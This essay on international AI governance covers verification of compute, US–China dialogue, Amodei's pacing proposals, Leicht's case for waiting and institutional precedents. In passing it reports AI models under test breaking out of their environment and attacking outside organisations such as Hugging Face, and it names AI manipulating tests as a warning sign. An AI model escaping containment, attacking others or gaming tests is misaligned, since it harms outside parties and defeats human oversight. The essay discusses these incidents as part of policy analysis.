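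Several of these measures would develop verification in the United States. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, would lead a consortium with industry to build prototypes, set up hardware testbeds, hold prize competitions and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Intelligence agencies would separately learn to find and monitor large amounts of compute in other countries without those countries' permission.

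The last two recommendations are international. Recommendation 22 is to use the US–China dialogue to develop common guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research. The two governments would also discuss which verification technologies they might use, and whether to audit each other or bring in a third party. The Institute for Progress cites as a precedent the voluntary safety commitments that American and Chinese companies signed in Seoul in 2024. The precedent is modest, since the companies did not agree to let anyone check them.

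Under recommendation 23, countries with national AI institutes would work on the same guidelines and on technical capacity for verification. The existing network would cooperate with China, which is not a member. Other countries matter partly because American and Chinese developers both use large amounts of computing power abroad. The White House says Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

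The Institute for Progress describes these measures as creating "option value", meaning that governments pay a little now to have a choice later. The test-ban commission costs about $150 million a year, so a similar AI programme would cost about $750 million over five years. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, fears that a swarm of misaligned AI agents could soon cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If one such attack would cost $200 billion, then on a rough calculation the programme would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of an attack by about 0.4 percentage points.

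Cost is therefore a weak objection to building the institution early. The stronger objections are that it would not reduce the danger at all, or would get in the way of something better.

### Amodei's three steps

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their test environment and attacked outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps to slow the growth of AI capabilities:

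1. Companies give outside evaluators continuous access, similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Amodei writes that the steps need not happen strictly in order. Anthropic has begun the first step on its own. Amodei compares this step to regulators' practice of sometimes placing supervisors inside banks. Such evaluators would learn skills that an international inspectorate needs, though so far they work by invitation.

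In Amodei's summary of the plan, international agreement comes last and has the least detail. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for coordination with China on safety while keeping export controls in place. He welcomes the new incident hotline between the two governments but considers a complete halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the essay's policy requests include three bills to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

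Amodei also sets a limit on how far democracies should slow down alone. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes him as writing in the first essay that a slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian countries. The Institute for Progress estimates the American lead at about eight months, and thinks stricter controls and better security might extend it to over two years in the best case. Eight months would be too short to develop the verification system that Harack and colleagues describe, and even two years might be too short. A domestic slowdown may therefore not allow enough time to build the tools for a deal with China, which is a good reason to start work on them before the slowdown begins.

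Tighter chip controls could also make a deal harder to reach. Goldstein and Salib think China will reject an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and a campaign to lengthen the American lead may look like an attempt to keep it there. Shultz criticises Amodei for inflaming relations with the country whose cooperation the United States most needs. The controls might work as leverage if the United States were clearly willing to relax them in return for inspections, but Amodei proposes to keep them.

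### Leicht's case for waiting

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, written before the events of 2026, Anton Leicht argues that governments almost certainly won't build useful international institutions before powerful AI arrives. Leicht thinks advocates mistake a political problem for a design problem, and keep improving their proposals even though the countries that matter have no reason to accept any of them.

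According to Leicht, the United States needs little from other countries because it can regulate its own developers. China cannot lead an effort without American support, since governments that joined might lose access to American chips and models. Middle powers have little leverage and know less about AI than the countries they want to restrain. Even if verification became technically possible, it would require the United States and China to expose closely guarded secrets.

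Governments also disagree about how important AI is. Leicht cites an American plan that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. The plan put India in the second tier and split the EU across tiers. Neither fought hard to change it, which Leicht takes as a sign that their diplomats had not understood what was at stake.

Finally, Leicht argues that governments will abandon early bargains as their views change. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law about products. When AI became a major political issue, ministers and heads of government took over from the officials who had negotiated the details, reopened the compromises and almost let the law fail. An international agreement that begins with deepfakes and eventually covers military power would probably have a similar history.

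Leicht instead expects narrow agreements after a shock, such as a serious cyberattack, the spread of dangerous AI to a rogue state, mass migration caused by economic disruption, or an arms race that becomes too expensive for the countries leading it. Leicht's model for the arms race case is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Britain and the United States accepted when Britain could no longer afford to compete and the Americans had little need for more ships. The other model is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which dealt with one danger from one country.

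Leaders would negotiate such agreements in a hurry. Leicht therefore wants experts to prepare short proposals in advance, written in the language of security or labour policy, so that leaders could adopt one part without the rest. Leicht also wants officials in countries that often mediate, such as Switzerland and Qatar, to learn enough about AI to help with the negotiations.

However, the Iran deal is a poor argument against building institutions early. Governments could write a narrow agreement with demanding inspections because the IAEA already existed and already worked in Iran. Without it, they would have had to found an inspectorate during the crisis. The naval treaty needed no such agency because battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. AI chips, like Iran's centrifuges, are much easier to hide.

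The first serious AI crisis could also do irreversible damage, which is why Chesterman and Hall reject waiting for one. But the attack on Hugging Face changed the debate while doing little economic damage. Smaller shocks can evidently come before a serious crisis, though nobody can count on it.

### What 2026 changed

Some of Leicht's premises have aged badly, while others look stronger than before:

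| Leicht's premise | Events of 2026 | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The United States needs nothing from others on AI | It opened a dialogue and an incident channel with China | Less than before, though neither commits it to any limit |
| A Chinese-led effort will fail without American support | 38 countries became founding members of China's organisation | Mostly, since China is the only member near the frontier |
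| Middle powers neither care nor have leverage | Leaders and ministers from 21 countries called for a new institution | They care more, but have little more leverage |
| Verification costs the great powers too many secrets | American companies promised outside audits | Yes, between governments |
| Governments disagree about AI's importance | AI incidents and warnings from the labs drew wide attention | Partly |
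| Early bargains will be overtaken | Proposals changed within months | Yes, more clearly than before |

American interests have changed the most. In Leicht's account, the United States could solve its AI problems alone, but it needs China to slow down too if it wants to slow its own companies for longer than their lead lasts. Amodei and the employees have made this argument familiar in Washington, though the administration has not adopted it.

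Leicht also thought a wake-up call was becoming less likely as policymakers grew used to progress in AI. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast (josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*). People can worry about AI without supporting foreign inspectors, and their worries include jobs and electricity as well as loss of control. At the UN's July meeting in Geneva, governments still ranked help with building their own AI capacity above safety.

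The speed of these changes supports Leicht's warning about early bargains. OpenAI's plan for an international body changed between May and July. The employees asked only for preparation in July, and Amodei called for an actual slowdown in September. An agreement negotiated at the start of the year could have looked out of date by autumn.

Conditional agreements may last longer. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) suggests that the two governments agree on warning signs and how to respond to them. The signs could include AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or unusual jumps in computing. If the signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, both countries would slow or pause specified work.

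The Institute for Progress similarly suggests thresholds at which people and computing power would shift to safety research or useful products. People who disagree about whether AI will reach a threshold can still agree on what should happen if it does. Leicht would probably answer that leaders will reinterpret the conditions once they apply. They may well do so, but they would at least start from a text that both sides had discussed calmly.

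### Can a weak body block a stronger one?

An early institution might become permanent without ever gaining the powers it needs. GATT remained provisional for 47 years, and the test-ban commission has operated for thirty years without its treaty entering into force. Governments could also point to a busy AI secretariat as proof that they were dealing with the problem. The seismologists who prepared the test ban met for more than 17 years before full negotiations began, and their work gave governments something to show in the meantime.

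Nate Soares of MIRI, which proposes a treaty to halt superintelligence, sees a similar danger in the employees' letter. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, Soares objects that phrases such as "security measures" make the problem seem manageable by normal methods, when he thinks such measures would be futile against AI that was rapidly improving itself. Mowshowitz replies that the ambiguity was deliberate and worthwhile, because people can support preparation without agreeing on how bad the danger is.

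The record does not show that weak bodies usually stay weak. The IAEA gained much wider inspection rights when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and ICAO went from voluntary assessments to compulsory audits in less than three years. There is also little evidence that the bodies waiting for their treaties to take effect caused the delays. The US Senate rejected the test ban for other reasons, and a smaller commission in Vienna probably would not have changed the vote.

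A founding text can make it harder for governments to present an AI body as a complete answer. Governments gave the provisional aviation organisation a maximum life of three years, so they had to replace it or let it close. An AI body could have a similar expiry date and regularly publish a list of the violations it could not detect.

### Rival blocs

China already has an AI organisation, and OpenAI wants the United States to lead another. If each organisation develops its own standards and trains its own inspectors, their members may find it harder to accept a common system later. The Toda Peace Institute makes a related criticism of Amodei's plan. It argues that a closed coalition of democracies will struggle with verification and legitimacy, even though an engineered disease or an uncontrolled AI system would threaten people inside and outside the coalition.

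Blocs are already forming, and waiting to build the institution won't prevent them. This is the usual defence of building it first, but it does not justify adding to the blocs. The nuclear test ban offers a better answer, because scientists from both sides of the Cold War designed its monitoring network together. They could agree about seismic waves even though their governments disagreed about much else.

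AI testing could bring rivals together in the same way if China's experts took part from the beginning. The objection is therefore a good reason to start with a technical group open to both sides, and to be wary of a political organisation led by either. Chesterman and Hall's coalition of middle powers falls between the two. It could admit the United States and China, but they might see an agency founded without them as an attempt to restrain them.

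### Building without a right of access

An agency that cannot enter a data centre cannot enforce a limit on training there. This is a valid objection to building the institution first when the aim is a halt between rivals, because inspectors trained in advance would still need permission from the country they suspected, as the test-ban commission's inspectors do today.

*I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (Wagman, 2026) argues that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control, because private companies do most of the work. Wagman, who chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), wants expert panels to assess companies and countries, and governments to reward compliance with market access. FATF changed behaviour without waiting for a long treaty ratification. Its methods could work for AI products sold abroad, although Wagman also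 considers an understanding between the United States and China essential.

Early technical work can also make states less afraid to grant a right of access. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. If trials showed that a power meter and a sealed device could check a data centre reliably, a treaty would not have to let foreign inspectors see the code. Negotiators could then ask for much less access, which may be the most useful thing an early programme could do for them.

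### If the treaty has to create the agency

MIRI's draft treaties both set limits on AI and create the agency that would enforce them. This makes sense because the agency's powers are part of what governments would be agreeing to. A government deciding whether to stop frontier development will want to know who can order an inspection on its territory, and MIRI's two drafts differ on this. A body founded earlier with the wrong voting rules might be worse than none, because its members would resist giving up their seats.

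Still, no agency could recruit inspectors and develop its tools within the 120 days the first draft allows for moving chips to monitored sites, so somebody would have to prepare both beforehand.

The argument for building before a treaty is much stronger for an agency's staff and equipment than for the council that decides who has broken the rules, and governments can set these up separately. ICAO inherited its predecessor's secretary general and draft standards, while the Chicago Convention supplied the permanent rules. Governments could similarly use an AI treaty to create a new council and put an already trained secretariat and tested equipment under its direction.

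### The precedents compared

The table compares the precedents. In it, the test ban's early work includes both the scientists' group and the later commission.

| Precedent | Work began | Legal basis at the start | Powers before the substantive treaty | Powers only after it | Why states consented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 1957 | Founding agreement | Inspecting facilities that states submitted | Inspecting all declared peaceful nuclear material in most countries | They wanted reactors and fuel, and feared new nuclear powers |
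| Civil aviation | 1945 | Interim agreement | Drafting standards, giving advice | Standards that states must apply or report differences from; later, compulsory audits | Their airlines needed foreign airspace |
| Basel Committee | 1975 | Decision by central bank governors | Agreeing standards, reviewing members | No treaty followed | Bank failures, and fear of being undercut by laxer countries |
| FATF | 1989 | Decision by the G7 | Evaluating and listing countries | No treaty followed | Their banks needed access to financial centres |
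| Chemical weapons commission | 1993 | Signed treaty awaiting entry into force | Training inspectors, writing procedures | Routine and challenge inspections | A fixed starting date, and the loss of influence for those outside |
| Nuclear test ban | 1976 | Mandate from a disarmament conference; from 1996, a decision by the treaty's signatories | Running sensors, sharing data, rehearsing inspections | On-site inspections, still not available | Most wanted an end to testing; nine have yet to ratify |

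Only the IAEA regularly inspected sites before the substantive treaty it later served, and it already had a founding treaty. The aviation and financial bodies gained influence early because they did not have to look for anything hidden.

States mostly consented because they wanted fuel, air routes, bank accounts or a say in decisions, and the quality of the institution had little to do with it. A country without its own frontier developers might accept inspections in return for chips or models. The United States and China have little to gain from such an offer, and the main thing each could want from an AI agreement is restraint by the other. An early programme would help most if it showed each government that it could detect in time whether the other was failing to show restraint.

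The clearest example of verification helping to bring about an agreement is the 1988 experiment in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions. Scher and Thiergart similarly expect effective verification to make agreements easier to reach. It can help when a government won't sign because it fears others will cheat, but not when the government simply wants to keep its weapons or its AI projects.

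### An order of steps for AI

Supporters disagree about where to begin. Ball would start with the United States and China, and Chesterman and Hall with middle powers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to begin with domestic regulation, although the group's own earlier plan put international coordination first. These starting points are compatible, because most of the early work needs no agreement between rivals. A possible order is:

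1. Governments fund verification research at home and require their own developers to keep records that outsiders could later check.
2. Intelligence agencies improve their estimates of how many AI chips other countries have and where they are.
3. National AI institutes, including China's, agree on common tests and look for hidden training runs at data centres whose owners have volunteered.
4. The United States and China agree on warning signs through their existing dialogue. Each then invites the other's engineers to measure a harmless training run at one of its data centres.
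5. A small secretariat inside an existing organisation keeps the results, a list of trained inspectors and several short draft agreements for different crises. It closes after a fixed period unless governments renew it.
6. The United States and China give inspectors a lasting right to enter declared data centres. This is the first step that needs binding consent from the countries under inspection.
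7. The two governments add limits on training, challenge inspections at undeclared sites and agreed penalties. Countries that host their computing, such as Thailand, accept the same inspections.

A government can withdraw from any step on this list that comes before the right of entry, and it would be most likely to do so when it had something to hide. The early steps therefore cannot replace a binding right of entry, but they can make it quicker to carry out. The experiments would also show which limits inspectors could realistically check, before anyone wrote them into a treaty.

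If a crisis came early, the two governments could go straight to granting inspectors a right of entry, using whatever people and equipment they had. Inspectors could count chips almost immediately, but reliably telling what a rival's chips were computing would probably require several more years of technical work.
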